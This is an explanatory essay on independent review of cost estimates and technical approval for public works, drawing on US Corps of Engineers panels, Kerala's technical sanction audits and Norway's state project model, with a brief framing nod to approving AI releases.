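# Independent technical approval, from public works to AI releases

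## What it means to separate technical approval from carrying out the work

Technical approval is a decision, made before work begins or a product is released, that a proposal meets stated standards and that its estimates are sound. Governments have long required it for roads, dams and public buildings, and they often bar the body that will do the work from giving the approval. Banks and aircraft makers are subject to versions of the same rule, and companies that release AI systems now face the question of who should approve their releases.

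Building a flood wall in the United States takes several separate decisions. The US Army Corps of Engineers, the federal agency that plans and builds such works, studies the river and compares alternatives. If the estimated cost exceeds $200 million, the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* generally requires a panel of outside experts to examine the study while it is under way. The head of the Corps, the Chief of Engineers, then signs a report recommending one of the alternatives. Congress next decides whether to authorise construction, in effect judging whether the public wants the wall. Funding requires a further decision, and many projects that Congress authorised in earlier acts still have none, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Civil Works* (2026).

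So the wall needs approval on three points: that its design and estimate are sound, that people want it, and that there is money for it. None of these implies the others. The Indian Ministry of Finance's *Manual for Procurement of Works 2019* likewise puts administrative approval, technical sanction and the appropriation of funds under separate headings.

Technical approval comes before the work begins, when correcting a mistake still means changing a document. It differs from political approval, which settles whether a thing should exist, and financial approval, which settles whether to pay for it now. A legislature can give both of those without assessing the soil under the foundations. During the work, inspectors compare what the crew has built with the approved drawings, so a crew that follows a wrong drawing will pass. Auditors later compare the result and the spending with what the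 promoters promised. They may well find the error, but only after the money has been spent.

Independent technical approval involves two roles. The implementer designs, builds or releases something, and the reviewer checks the proposal but has no responsibility for delivering it. The reviewer usually has to judge at least one estimate, meaning a stated forecast on which the approval relies. In public works this is mostly the cost, but it can also be the load a bridge will carry, the loss a bank could suffer or the risk that a product will hurt someone.

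### Why implementers misjudge their own proposals

Cost estimates offer the best evidence here because they can eventually be checked against actual costs. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the budget when the decision to build was made with the final construction cost for 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects. Final costs were on average 28% above the estimates, and 86% of the projects cost more than estimated. The average overrun was largest for rail, at about 45%, and smallest for roads, at about 20%. Estimates showed no sign of improvement across seventy years. Individual projects can exceed their estimates by far more than the average. Boston's underground motorway, the "Big Dig", was forecast to cost $2.6 billion and ended up costing at least $16 billion, according to *Political Aspects of Forecasting* (Wachs, 2009).

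Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded by elimination that promoters deliberately understated costs. Honest technical errors should fall on both sides of the true cost, but the errors in these estimates did not. Optimism, the tendency to expect one's own project to go well, could explain why the estimates were too low. But forecasters who were merely optimistic should have learned something from decades of overruns, and the record showed no sign that they had. Promoters give a low number because it gets the project approved, and little happens to them when it proves wrong.

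In support, Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite earlier interviews in which planners, engineers and economists told Wachs that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's estimated costs and raised its expected ridership to please a local elected official. Wachs conceded that most of his evidence was circumstantial, and the 2002 study did not claim final proof that lying was the main cause.

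Others doubted that explanations other than lying had been ruled out. Access Magazine's *No Lying Game*, an early response, argued that assuming everyone lies trivialises how projects get chosen. The commentator thought liars were less common than professionals who earnestly believe their own low figures. In *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*, Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) reviewed the literature and noted that decisive proof of dishonesty had been difficult to find. The original group also shifted its emphasis. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) named behavioural bias as the root cause and wrote of both deliberate and non-deliberate underestimation.

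A stronger objection is statistical. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that overruns appear even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased, as long as someone uses the forecasts to choose projects. In an invented example, five bridges will each cost 100, and the estimates for them are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, which is right on average. A ministry that builds the two with the lowest estimates expects to pay 170 and pays 200, an overrun of about 18%. Two of the rejected bridges had estimates that were too high, but nobody finds out because they are never built. In the paper's model, forecast payoffs equal true payoffs on average across all candidates but exceed them on average among the selected projects, and the gap grows as the threshold for selection rises. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception occurs, but argue that a lopsided record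 of overruns cannot prove it.

The dispute over why projects overrun affects what a reviewer must be able to do. A reviewer can correct for optimism using figures from comparable finished projects. To counter deliberate understatement, the reviewer also needs the working papers behind the estimate and some power over the decision. Selection is harder to address, because the chosen projects may overrun as a group even if every estimate passes an honest review.

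A team can also share an assumption that none of its members thinks to question. When Eurotunnel, the company that owns the Channel Tunnel, sold shares to the public in 1987, its prospectus allowed 10% for unforeseen construction costs. Two hundred banks passed the figures on to investors unchanged, though relaying figures is not the same as checking them. The tunnel went on to cost twice the forecast. As Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out in 2002, the estimate held only if nothing went wrong, with no delays, no new safety requirements and no trouble with the geology. They class this as deception. Yet the World Bank had found the habit common enough to name it the "Everything Goes According to Plan" principle, and a habit that common can spread among estimators without anyone meaning to mislead.

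### Five questions about independence

Flyvbjerg, in *Misrepresentation Drives Projects*, concluded that independent specialists should examine promoters' forecasts. "Independent" can mean a great deal or very little, and it helps to break it into five questions:

1. Who appoints and pays the reviewer?
2. Who sets the standard that the proposal must meet?
3. What may the reviewer see?
4. Can the reviewer refuse?
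5. What happens when the design changes after the review?

The Corps of Engineers' outside panels do well on some of these and badly on others. The Chief of Engineers, whose agency writes the study, decides when the review takes place and signs the contract for it. But the contract goes to the National Academy of Sciences or a similar independent body, which sets up the panel and must exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. The federal government pays up to $500,000, a limit the Chief may lift. Congress asked the panels to judge the "adequacy and acceptability" of the Corps's methods, models and analyses, which in practice leaves the experts to apply the norms of their own professions. The panels can review the economic assumptions, the engineering analyses and the treatment of risk, and the Chief must also give them the public comments.

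The panel's greatest weakness is that it cannot stop a project by withholding approval, because its report is only advice. The Chief must consider the recommendations, answer them in writing, publish the report and the response, and send both to the committees of Congress that handle authorisation. That can embarrass a project's sponsors, but it does not bind them. If the panel misses its deadline, normally 60 days after public comment closes, it can lose even this influence, because the Chief must then complete the study without delay.

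Formal power to cancel a project does not help much if nobody uses it. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) follows Swedish road and rail schemes through a process in which the government must decide three times before construction starts, and can cancel each time. Yet when the government's transport agency proposes a new national plan, it usually drops fewer than a handful of schemes and often none. Costs rose by 28% on average for schemes that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, mostly because of very large increases in a minority of them. From go-ahead to completion, costs rose by only 7%. A reviewer who arrived at the last decision would therefore find fairly accurate estimates, but for projects that hardly anyone was still willing to drop. Eliasson argues that such early commitment also rewards whoever understated the cost at the start.

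A Corps panel dissolves before state governments and other agencies begin their own review of the project, so the panel never sees what the engineers change later. Two other rules cover some of these changes. If a project's features or estimated cost change significantly after authorisation, the Corps may have to go back to Congress. For flood and storm works, the Chief must also have independent experts review the detailed design and construction if the Chief judges that public safety requires it. The Chief has to consider whether a failure would threaten lives, whether the materials or techniques are new, and whether the design lacks a backup if one part fails. These rules can keep up with changes to a flood wall, which are slow, but approval of a product that its maker alters every few weeks would soon apply to a version that nobody uses.

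### What a second check is worth

Much depends on the reviewer's judgement being separate, as well as the reviewer's post. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a proposal has a 0.02 probability of containing a serious error, and that the reviewer catches 80% of such errors. The chance that an error is there and gets through is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4%, which is a fifth of the risk without the check.

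Now suppose that 30% of the errors rest on an assumption that the reviewer shares with the implementer, and so cannot catch. The reviewer still finds 80% of the rest. What gets through is 0.02 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.0088, or 0.88%, more than twice as much as before. Adding reviewers of the same kind, or better ones, does surprisingly little:

| Arrangement | Serious errors left in 10,000 proposals |
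|---|---|
| No review | 200 |
| One reviewer who catches 80% of all errors | 40 |
| One reviewer who shares the assumption behind 30% of errors | 88 |
| Two such reviewers, one after the other | about 66 |
| A reviewer who shares the assumption and catches everything else | 60 |

The fallible reviewer with an outside view leaves fewer errors than the flawless reviewer who shares the designers' assumption. These figures generously treat the designers' own error rate as fixed. If the designers grew careless because they expected someone to check their work, and their error rate rose above about 4.5%, the reviewer who shares their assumption would leave more errors than careful designers would with no reviewer.

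A separate reporting line removes one reason for going easy on a proposal, a boss who wants it approved, but it does not by itself make the reviewer's judgement independent. The two sides may still have the same training, software and data, and a reviewer who works through the implementer's own spreadsheet will repeat most of its errors. Building a second estimate from other sources takes longer, but a hidden assumption may then show up as a difference between the two estimates.

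The people who know most about a system are usually those who build it, so making reviewers more independent can mean they know less. The Corps's older procedure tried to preserve both knowledge and independence. As the National Academies described it, a study went up through a series of reviews that were generally more independent the further they were from the district office that had written it. The process was lengthy but arguably of high quality. Reviewers inside the agency would have known its methods well, but would also have been used to them and perhaps less likely to question them. Norway, where outside review has reduced cost overruns, requires more independence. Consultants who have been involved with a project may not take the contract to review it, as Odeck and colleagues explain. The rule excludes people with a stake in the estimate, but also some of those who know the project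 best. The consultants start from documents prepared by the responsible ministry or agency, so the implementer has a lot of influence over what they learn. If a system is new and its workings are a trade secret, the implementer may be the only source of knowledge about it.

Bringing the reviewer in early is one way to narrow the gap. When the Chief asks, the Corps's present panels may comment on a study while it is still being developed, which gives the experts time to learn about the project. But the more they help shape the study, the more of their own advice they later have to review.

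## Technical sanction of public works in India

Indian public works departments put knowledge ahead of independence in deciding who approves a design and its estimate. The approving engineer is normally a senior officer of the department that will build the work. The codes call this approval technical sanction.

The central government's *Draft Works Manual 2nd Edition* sets out the sequence of steps. Officials begin with a rough cost estimate and decide whether they accept the need for the work. Administrative approval and expenditure sanction follow a fuller preliminary estimate. Administrative approval is formal agreement to the work by the department that wants the building or road, and expenditure sanction is agreement to spend the money. Engineers then prepare the detailed design and estimate for technical sanction, and the government appropriates the funds. Contractors should bid only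 after that. This order avoids the cost of designing buildings that nobody will approve, but it means officials agree to a sum before anyone has worked out in detail what the building will cost.

In the southern state of Kerala, an engineer who gives technical sanction under the Public Works Department's manual is "satisfied about the suitability of work in all respects", according to the *Compliance Audit Report for the year ended 31 March 2022* (2024), which the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, submitted to the state's legislature. A competent authority must approve the design before anyone prepares the detailed estimate, and engineers must visit the site to see whether the design will work there. The estimate and drawings then go to the sanctioning engineer, who must check that the design suits the site, the quantities match the drawings, the prices come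 from the official schedule of rates, and the specifications are right for the job.

More expensive works need technical sanction from a more senior engineer. Under limits that Kerala set in 2019, an executive engineer, who runs a division, can sanction works of up to ₹1 crore (10 million rupees). A superintending engineer, who oversees several divisions, can sanction up to ₹2.5 crore, and a chief engineer can sanction any amount.

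A women's hostel at a college in Perambra, in northern Kerala, went through these steps slowly. The government gave administrative sanction in September 2011 for ₹1.5 crore, of which the University Grants Commission, a national funding body, was to pay ₹0.6 crore. The commission paid half its share in May 2013. The superintending engineer gave technical sanction only in August 2017, although the college had sent several reminders. The commission never paid the other half because the work had started so late. The department finished the hostel in February 2020 for ₹1.02 crore. The auditors blamed the delay on a procedural lapse in the department and mentioned no design flaw that would have justified it.

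Engineers in a hurry sometimes invite tenders before technical sanction. In October 2014 the Kerala government approved ₹4 crore for improving junctions and paving the shoulders of a road from Kazhakkoottam to Eanchackkal, without naming a source of funds. The department invited tenders on 3 December. Six days later the chief engineer gave technical sanction and entered a budget heading without checking that it had any money. The contractor finished in February 2015, but the department could not pay the ₹3.93 crore it owed until a court intervened, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report (Economic Sector) for the year ended 31 March 2017*.

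In Manipur, in the north-east, contractors carried out emergency works in 2024 after short-notice tenders. Officials then withheld administrative approval because the works did not match the estimated costs, so the department could not pay, according to The Sangai Express' *Admn Approval not given for works executed in 2024* (2025). Because the works were already finished, refusing approval could no longer prevent a bad project, and it left the contractors to bear the cost.

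### Official prices

An estimator who could choose prices freely could produce almost any total, so the codes restrict that choice. A data book lists the labour, materials and machine time that each unit of work needs, and a schedule of rates lists the prices. For example, a round concrete pile 1.2 metres across and nine metres long has a volume of π × 0.6² × 9, or about 10.18 cubic metres, and the national roads ministry's data book allows 10.17. In estimates for three bridges, Kerala's engineers allowed 11.869, about 17% more. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that this, together with a smaller excess on narrower piles, added ₹0.91 crore to the estimates. A reviewer could have caught the excess by calculating the pile's volume, and the chief engineer agreed to reduce the rate after the auditors caught it.

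Kerala has a separate body to set prices for its elected local councils, called panchayats. Under the Government of Kerala's *The Kerala Panchayat Raj (Execution of Public Works) Rules, 1997* (1997), each district has a technical committee chaired by the District Collector, the district's chief government administrator. The other members are a superintending engineer, a finance official, the district's statistical and labour officers, and an expert with a civil engineering degree. The committee considers market prices and, subject to general directions from the state, publishes rates that apply from 1 April each year. It may set a different rate for part of a district if it gives reasons.

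Panchayat engineers must base their estimates on these rates. A panchayat also needs the committee's consent to accept a tender more than 5% above the estimate, or to overspend by more than 5% on work it carries out itself. The engineer who writes an estimate therefore does not set its prices, and most of the people who set them do not serve in an engineering role.

Even with fixed prices, engineers still choose the method. The data book has separate rates for digging by hand and by machine, and digging by hand can cost up to four times as much. The estimate for one road-safety project in Kerala used the manual rate for excavation, although the contract specified machines and the contractor used them. The contractor gained ₹0.89 crore from the difference. The chief engineer who had given technical sanction said he had accepted the field engineers' view that manual digging was necessary.

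### A reviewer from the same department

A chief engineer who has not seen the site must often trust those who have, and the department's structure gives him little reason to doubt them. Kerala's chief engineer for buildings helps the government plan and carry out its building programme, and also sanctions the largest estimates. A superintending engineer may sanction an estimate, invite the tenders and sign the contract. These reviewers do well on the questions about access and the power to refuse, out of the five about independence, but they work for the implementer. Design is more separate, because the chief architect and another chief engineer supply the drawings for buildings.

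Guidelines that Kerala issued in 2007 removed even the separation between a senior officer and his subordinates. An agency outside the Public Works Department could now issue the technical sanction for work the state gave it, provided the cost stayed within 15% of the amount in the administrative sanction. In 2013 the managing director of the Kerala State Construction Corporation, a state-owned builder, sanctioned the estimates for five roads that his own corporation was to build.

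Those estimates used the roads ministry's data, which already include 10% for overheads, but added another 5% under a state order meant for different data. The figures behind the administrative sanction also included the extra 5%, so the error passed two approvals. The managing director later told legislators that the corporation had recovered the overpayment of ₹1.28 crore, according to the Kerala Legislative Assembly's *Seventy Sixth Report* (2025).

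Software can spread an error in the same way. Kerala's engineers issue technical sanctions through a program called PRICE. The estimates for 16 road works allowed 10% or 20% for overheads instead of the correct 5%, and the chief engineer told the auditors that users could not change the program's 10% setting. The excess came to only about ₹650,000.

### What auditors found in sanctioned estimates

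The most expensive of these double counts involved bitumen, the black binder in road surfaces. Since 2004, Kerala had told contractors on all but small roadworks to buy their own bitumen, and had reimbursed what they actually paid. In October 2013, the state adopted the Delhi Schedule of Rates. The prices in that schedule date from an earlier period, so engineers add a percentage, called the cost index, to update them. Each rule made sense separately, but adding the index to bitumen counted the change in its price twice, because the state was already reimbursing the actual price.

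Suppose, using made-up figures, that the schedule prices a quantity of bitumen at 100 and the index adds 30. The contractor buys it for 125 and is reimbursed in full. His bill for the road, which uses the estimate's rates, also includes 130 for bitumen. If the engineer who passes the bill deducts only 100, the contractor is overpaid by 30.

Auditors found this mistake in nine of 30 works that the state carried out in 2014–15 for the National Games, a sports event. The chief engineer had sanctioned four of the nine estimates and a superintending engineer the other five. Executive engineers could have corrected the mistake when they paid the bills, but did not. The excess came to ₹3.67 crore. A decade later, the Kerala Legislative Assembly's accounts committee heard that the department had recovered the money on eight works. The ninth was in court, with about ₹0.29 crore still outstanding.

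Nine works out of 30 is a high share, but these were all projects for one event, so it cannot serve as an error rate for Kerala's roads. The audit of government buildings for 2019–22 has a better sample. The auditors drew 104 of the 513 works in five of the department's 16 building divisions, using stratified random sampling. They took every work above ₹10 crore, a quarter of those between ₹1 crore and ₹10 crore, and a tenth of the smaller ones. Large buildings are therefore overrepresented, and the raw shares do not apply directly to all 513. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India reported these problems among the 104:

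| Finding | Works |
|---|---|
| Chief engineer gave technical sanction without the structural design | 3 |
| Scope changed after work began because of problems at the site | 7 |
| Department arranged the work before the land was fully clear | 34 |
| Work ran late, by between 1 and 50 months | 87 |

The three cases without a structural design are the most serious failures of technical sanction itself, since the engineer approved an estimate for a structure that was not yet fully designed. Two of the three were hospital buildings. Builders later had to omit items, add others and change the concrete mix. The chief engineer admitted all three cases and gave no reason. In the seven works with site problems, the estimates lacked items that ground conditions made necessary because the sites had been poorly investigated, and three of the works needed another ₹2.78 crore. The delays are weaker evidence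 against the estimates, because the pandemic and late requests from other departments also held up work.

Audits like these can establish that serious errors get past the sanctioning engineer, but not how many errors the engineer stops, because auditors count the faults left in sanctioned estimates and not the estimates that were corrected or sent back. Auditors also publish only the findings they consider important, so their reports contain little about sound estimates.

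Some audit findings depend on a strict reading of the standard. For seven bridges, engineers assumed that steel formwork, the mould for wet concrete, would last for between 4 and 18 uses instead of the 40 in the Delhi schedule, and they budgeted for more expensive supports. The auditors put the extra cost at ₹10.66 crore. The chief engineers said the sites had required a different method, but the auditors replied that the standard figures should apply at any site. An engineer responsible for judging whether a design suits its site could reasonably disagree with the auditors, so part of the extra cost may reflect difficult ground rather than waste.

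A bad estimate can also do harm after the contract is signed. The audit of road contracts for 2014–17 found that the department had revised the estimates for 63 works after awarding the contracts. In ten of these, spending stayed within the limit, but engineers had cut safety features that were in the original estimates, such as crash barriers, warning signs and retaining walls. The chief engineer's reasons included omissions from the original estimates and the need to stay within the sanctioned cost.

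### Outside experts in Kerala's local councils

Kerala once recruited thousands of outside reviewers, mainly because its local councils lacked expertise. In August 1996 the state launched the People's Plan Campaign and promised the councils about 35% of its development budget. *Campaign for Democratic Decentralisation in Kerala* (Isaac, 2000) records that they received ₹1,025 crore in 1997–98, compared with about ₹20 crore a year in unrestricted funds before the campaign. In 1996–97 the state had given the councils money to start planning, but none produced a plan. Most divided the money equally among their members, who spent it mainly on roads.

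The state had chosen to hand over power first and build capacity afterwards. Vijayanand (2009) defended this in *Kerala*, arguing that opponents would have blocked a gradual transfer. He was the senior civil servant in charge of local government, and Isaac belonged to the State Planning Board, so both accounts come from inside the reform.

Councils now had far more projects than their staff could examine. Isaac wanted experts from universities, laboratories and firms to support them while the civil service adjusted. About 5,000 members of a Volunteer Technical Corps sat on committees that appraised and approved the councils' proposals for the 1997–98 plans.

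Each road or building in an approved plan still needed its own technical sanction. Under the panchayat works rules, this comes from the engineer in charge of the panchayat's works. If the panchayat has no engineer of the required grade, it must get the sanction from an engineer in a government department or a nearby council. This can bring in an outsider, but only incidentally, because the rule does not otherwise stop the engineer who supervised the estimate from sanctioning it.

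The rules also let the state entrust technical sanction to outside experts, a panel or a technical institution, by special or general order. The volunteers therefore had power over an individual estimate only if such an order gave it to them, not because they sat on an appraisal committee. Residents can also do some checking, since engineers must attach a note in the local language listing materials, prices, days of labour and wages, and anyone may ask to see an estimate that has both sanctions.

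The shortage of staff eased over the following decade. The state decided in July 2000 to move surplus engineers to local governments, moved them in 2002–03, and created a common engineering service for all local governments in 2008. Vijayanand's list of the reform's milestones includes each of these steps but has no separate entry for the volunteer committees. Panchayats now prepare their plans with village assemblies and working groups and send them to a District Planning Committee, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Audit Report (LSGIs) Kerala for the period ended March 2023*.

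Outside experts still help with planning, but in smaller numbers. The Hindu's *LSGD stipulates limits to appointment of experts in local body planning committees* reports that the state has capped experts at 15% of a local planning committee's members. The state had already barred councils from appointing close relatives of elected representatives, after a few councils had done so.

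## Outside review of cost estimates in Norway

In Norway, private consultants check the cost estimates of the largest state projects before parliament votes on the money. The government introduced the scheme in 2000 and researchers have tracked the projects since, so the record of what the reviews have achieved is unusually long.

Several large state projects badly overran their budgets in the 1990s, and the National Audit Office commented on the problem. According to Odeck and colleagues, a working group from several ministries then examined 11 projects and found that eight had cost more than planned. The main problems were growing project scope and rising planning and contract costs, according to *The Norwegian state project model*, a presentation by Hanssen (2025), a senior official at the Norwegian Ministry of Finance. The working group wanted ministries to plan projects and estimate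 costs in a standard way.

The scheme at first covered projects of 500 million kroner or more, and consultants reviewed only the final estimate and the plan for managing the work. By then the agency had already decided what it wanted to build, so from 2005 the government added an earlier review of whether the agency has chosen the right kind of solution, for example a bridge rather than a tunnel or a better ferry.

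### Two reviews before parliament votes

The current rules are in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *R-108/25 The State project model* (2025), a circular to all ministries that took effect in November 2025. They apply to state projects with an estimated total budget above 1 billion kroner, or 300 million for digital projects. They also apply when the state funds or guarantees a large project built by someone else, such as a municipality.

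The ministry responsible for the project first describes the problem and compares doing nothing with at least two solutions. Consultants review this comparison, and the responsible minister has six months from their final report to bring a recommendation to the Cabinet, which chooses a solution or stops the project. An agency then works out the chosen solution in detail, and consultants review the cost estimate and the management plan. The Cabinet then decides whether to propose the project to parliament, the Storting, which sets the budget.

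Several of Norway's biggest builders are exempt from some or all of this review. The rules exempt the state's direct investments in oil and gas, the regional health authorities (which build hospitals), and Statnett (which builds the power grid). The state-owned companies Nye Veier (roads) and Bane NOR (railways) go through the first review but arrange their own checks of the final estimate.

Seven groups of firms have held the agreement to carry out the reviews since September 2023, according to the Concept research programme's *The State Project Model for large investment projects*. The Finance Ministry funds the programme, a research group at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology that follows the projects. The Finance Ministry and the ministry responsible for the project jointly commission the consultants for each review.

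The Finance Ministry's role makes these reviewers more independent than Kerala's chief engineers. The ministry sets the standard and holds the agreement with the consultants, and it has an interest in keeping costs down. But the ministry that wants the project still decides when it is ready for review, and its agency supplies the documents. The consultants cannot stop a project. The Cabinet may go ahead against their advice, and the Storting may set a higher or lower budget than they recommend. However, a project covered by the rules cannot reach the Storting without a review of its final estimate. The Finance Ministry grants no exemptions from this second review, though it can waive the first if there is really only one alternative to doing nothing.

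The ban on consultants reviewing projects they have already worked on does not stop a firm from doing other work for the same agency. Menon Business Economics (2015) and two partner firms studied cost growth in four building projects for Statsbygg, the state's building agency, while also holding an agreement with the Finance Ministry to review large state projects. There is no sign that this overlap influenced any review, but a firm that hopes for more work from an agency has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

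### From base estimate to budget

The cost review starts from the agency's base estimate. This adds up the known quantities and prices, with an allowance for items that the project will certainly need but that nobody has specified yet. It contains nothing for risk. Suppose that a new road has a base estimate of 940 million kroner. (All the figures for this road are invented.)

The agency then analyses the uncertainty. Any quantity or price may turn out higher or lower than assumed, and contractors may charge more if they are busy. The agency also estimates how likely certain events are and what each would cost. A one-in-four chance of unstable ground that would cost 160 million adds 40 million on average. If other risks add 20 million, the expected cost of the road is 1,000 million.

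The analysis produces a range of possible costs, with a probability for each part of the range. If the costs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 1,000 million and a standard deviation of 100 million, the final cost has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 900 and 1,100 million.

Two points in this range matter most. P50 is the cost that the project has a 50% chance of not exceeding, which here is 1,000 million. P85 is the cost that it has an 85% chance of not exceeding. In a normal distribution, P85 lies 1.036 standard deviations above the mean:

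P85 = 1,000 + 1.036 × 100 ≈ 1,104 million kroner

The agency also draws up a ranked list of cuts it could make if costs rose too far, such as a simpler rest area. The recommended budget is normally P85 minus the value of these cuts. If they are worth 30 million, the budget is 1,074 million. The Storting adopts this figure as the ceiling.

The agency does not get all of this to spend. Its own target is normally P50, and under the arrangement that Odeck and colleagues describe, it needs its ministry's consent to go higher. If the agency controlled the whole 1,074 million, it would have little reason to finish the road for less.

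The consultants review the agency's documents, look for likely pitfalls and make their own estimate of the cost and its uncertainty. Even if they agree with the agency about the expected cost, they may recommend a different budget. For example, if they put the standard deviation at 150 million instead of 100 million, P85 rises to about 1,155 million and the road's budget increases by 52 million.

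This kind of disagreement is common in defence projects. *External quality assurance of defence investment projects*, a study by Norway's defence research institute (FFI), found that outside reviewers consistently rated the uncertainty higher than project teams did. The reviewers may well be right, since planners are usually optimistic. But reviewers also have a reason to be cautious, because an overrun embarrasses them more than a budget that turns out too large.

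The second review took 195 days on average, according to *Kartlegging av tid og kostnader ved KS-ordningen* (2016), a survey of the time and money the scheme takes. Possible reasons for long reviews included unready projects and incomplete documents.

### How often projects exceed their budgets

Odeck and colleagues made the clearest before-and-after comparison. They compared final cost with budget, which they treated as a P85 figure, for 18 large road projects estimated before 2000 and 22 estimated from 2000 onwards. All the projects were near or above 500 million kroner at 2012 prices. Before the reviews, 13 of the 18 projects went over budget, and the average project cost 13% more than its budget. Afterwards, only six of the 22 went over, and the average project cost 11% less than its budget. The worst overrun fell from about 71% to 20%.

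Later studies also cover other kinds of state project. Welde and Klakegg's *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022) used data from 96 projects, about a quarter of which went over budget. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) extended the count to 111 projects, and about three-quarters cost less than the Storting had allowed. Klakegg (2025), in *State of Norwegian Projects*, summarised the 2022 results and compared final costs with the P50 targets.

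| Study | Projects | Share over budget | Average final cost compared with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odeck and colleagues, before reviews | 18 roads | 72% | 13% above |
| Odeck and colleagues, after reviews began | 22 roads | 27% | 11% below |
| Welde and Klakegg | 96 of all types | about 25% | 4.8% below (94 projects) |
| *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* | 111 of all types | about 25% | 5% below |

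The samples behind the three rows for reviewed projects probably share many projects, so the rows are not three separate confirmations. The Concept programme produced or funded much of the research, which therefore depends indirectly on the ministry that runs the scheme. The figures describe finished projects. According to the 2024 study, some large projects still under construction were having trouble with costs and schedules, which could make the record worse.

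The projects in the 2024 study did worse on schedule than on budget. They finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their budget and their deadline.

A quarter of projects went over budget, which is low by international standards but more than the method should produce. If the budgets were true P85 figures, only 15% of the 96 projects, or about 14, should have exceeded them, but about 24 did. If the projects were independent of one another, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

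Some of the gap may come from the list of cuts, because the Storting's budget is lower than P85. The invented road has a 15% chance of costing more than its P85 of 1,104 million kroner, but a 23% chance of exceeding its budget of 1,074 million. If its managers never make the listed cuts, they should expect an overrun rate of 23% even with perfect estimates.

The P50 targets are a clearer test because nobody deducts anything from them. Half of all projects should finish below P50, but only 41% did, according to Klakegg. A shortfall that large would happen by chance about one time in ten. The average project cost 4.4% more than its target, partly because the large overruns were bigger than the large savings. The estimates therefore seem slightly too low, and seem to allow too little for projects that go badly wrong.

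Odeck and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the road projects. They found that the road authorities had started to overestimate costs systematically. On average, final costs were 3% below the consultants' estimates and 11% below the authorities' estimates. The difference between the two was statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is fairly weak evidence.

A P85 figure should be higher than the average final cost, because its purpose is to leave a margin. For the invented road, the expected cost is about 9% below P85, so an average saving of 11% does not prove that the authorities' estimates were too high. The budgets were too low to count as P85 figures, since 27% of the projects went over budget. The study's definitions imply that the consultants' figures were also meant as P85. If so, final costs only 3% below them suggest that they were too low as well. *Evaluation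 of Probabilistic Project Cost Estimates* (2021) makes the general point that the test has to match the type of estimate.

### Better estimates or bigger budgets

A government can reduce overruns by setting larger budgets, even if its estimates don't improve. If it moves its budgets from P50 to P85, the share of projects that go over budget falls from 50% to 15%, even though each project costs the same as it would have before.

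Norway's road authorities only began to use probability-based estimates in the mid-1990s, according to Klakegg, so the estimates from before 2000 were probably not all P85s in today's sense. Some of the improvement could therefore come from comparing newer budgets that include a margin with older ones that did not.

The road projects allow a rough comparison between the reviews and a fixed mark-up. If 27% had been added to every estimate for the 18 older projects, with no review or new information, the average project would have gone from 13% over budget to 11% under, because 1.13 ÷ 1.27 is about 0.89. The standard deviation of the overruns, which measures how much they vary from project to project, would have fallen from 21.5 to about 17 percentage points. The 22 reviewed projects averaged 11% under budget, with a standard deviation of 17.2 points. By these two measures, the reviews did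 no better than the mark-up. The worst overrun was smaller with the reviews, at 20% compared with about 34% with the mark-up, but that comparison depends on a single project in each group.

*Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, a comparison of Norway and Sweden based on documents and ten interviews, also points to larger budgets, concluding that Norway avoids cost escalation largely because it anticipates the escalation and budgets for it.

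Comparing smaller and larger roads gives some evidence that the reviews helped. Odeck and colleagues found that roads costing less than 50 million kroner overran by an average of 10.9% before 2000 and 11.4% afterwards, while roads costing more than 100 million went from an average overrun of 9.4% to an average saving of 3.8%. This makes it unlikely that the road authorities simply became better at controlling costs on all roads.

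But the improvement also included large roads below the threshold for review. Odeck and colleagues thought the habits the reviews encouraged had spread to these projects, which go through the same estimating process as the reviewed ones. That process could itself explain the improvement, however, because its new methods came into use shortly before the reviews. An earlier study of Norwegian roads had suggested a reorganisation of the road authority as another possible cause. Welde and Klakegg credit both better estimating methods and outside review, but the available comparisons cannot separate their effects.

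Agencies left much of the money unspent, which a larger budget does not explain. An agency free to spend the whole budget would have had no reason to keep costs as close to the P50 target as the average project did. Keeping the reserve out of the agency's hands probably helped. A finance ministry could do that without hiring consultants, but it would then have to trust the agency's own target figure.

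Denmark sets its reserves more simply. Its transport ministry adds a fixed 50% to the estimates for roads and railways at the first review. At the second, it adds 30% for railways and 15% for roads. Outside consultants must also review projects above 250 million Danish kroner, so a comparison with Norway is more useful for deciding how to set a reserve than whether to require a review.

The Danish budgets have been very hard to exceed. Svejvig (2025), in *PROGRAM DENMARK*, presented early figures for both countries, which he marked as drafts that had not been through peer review:

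| Projects | Number | Share over budget | Average final cost compared with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish roads, fixed reserves | 10 | 0% | 42% below |
| Norwegian roads | 9 | 33% | 4.5% below |
| Danish railways, fixed reserves | 12 | 8% | 24% below |
| Norwegian railways | 9 | 11% | 5.4% below |

Denmark does better at avoiding overruns, but Norway's budgets were much closer to what the projects cost. A Danish road with a budget of 100 cost 58 on average, and the other 42 may have been unavailable for anything else for years. The fixed reserve cannot explain the whole gap. Even if the budget included a 30% reserve, the estimate without it would be about 77, still well above 58, so the estimates must have been too high or construction must have become cheaper.

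In principle, a P85 budget uses money better than a fixed percentage reserve, because a tunnel through unknown rock gets a larger reserve than a road across flat farmland. This works only if the uncertainty analysis can distinguish risky projects from safe ones, and the road data from before and after 2000 do not show that it can.

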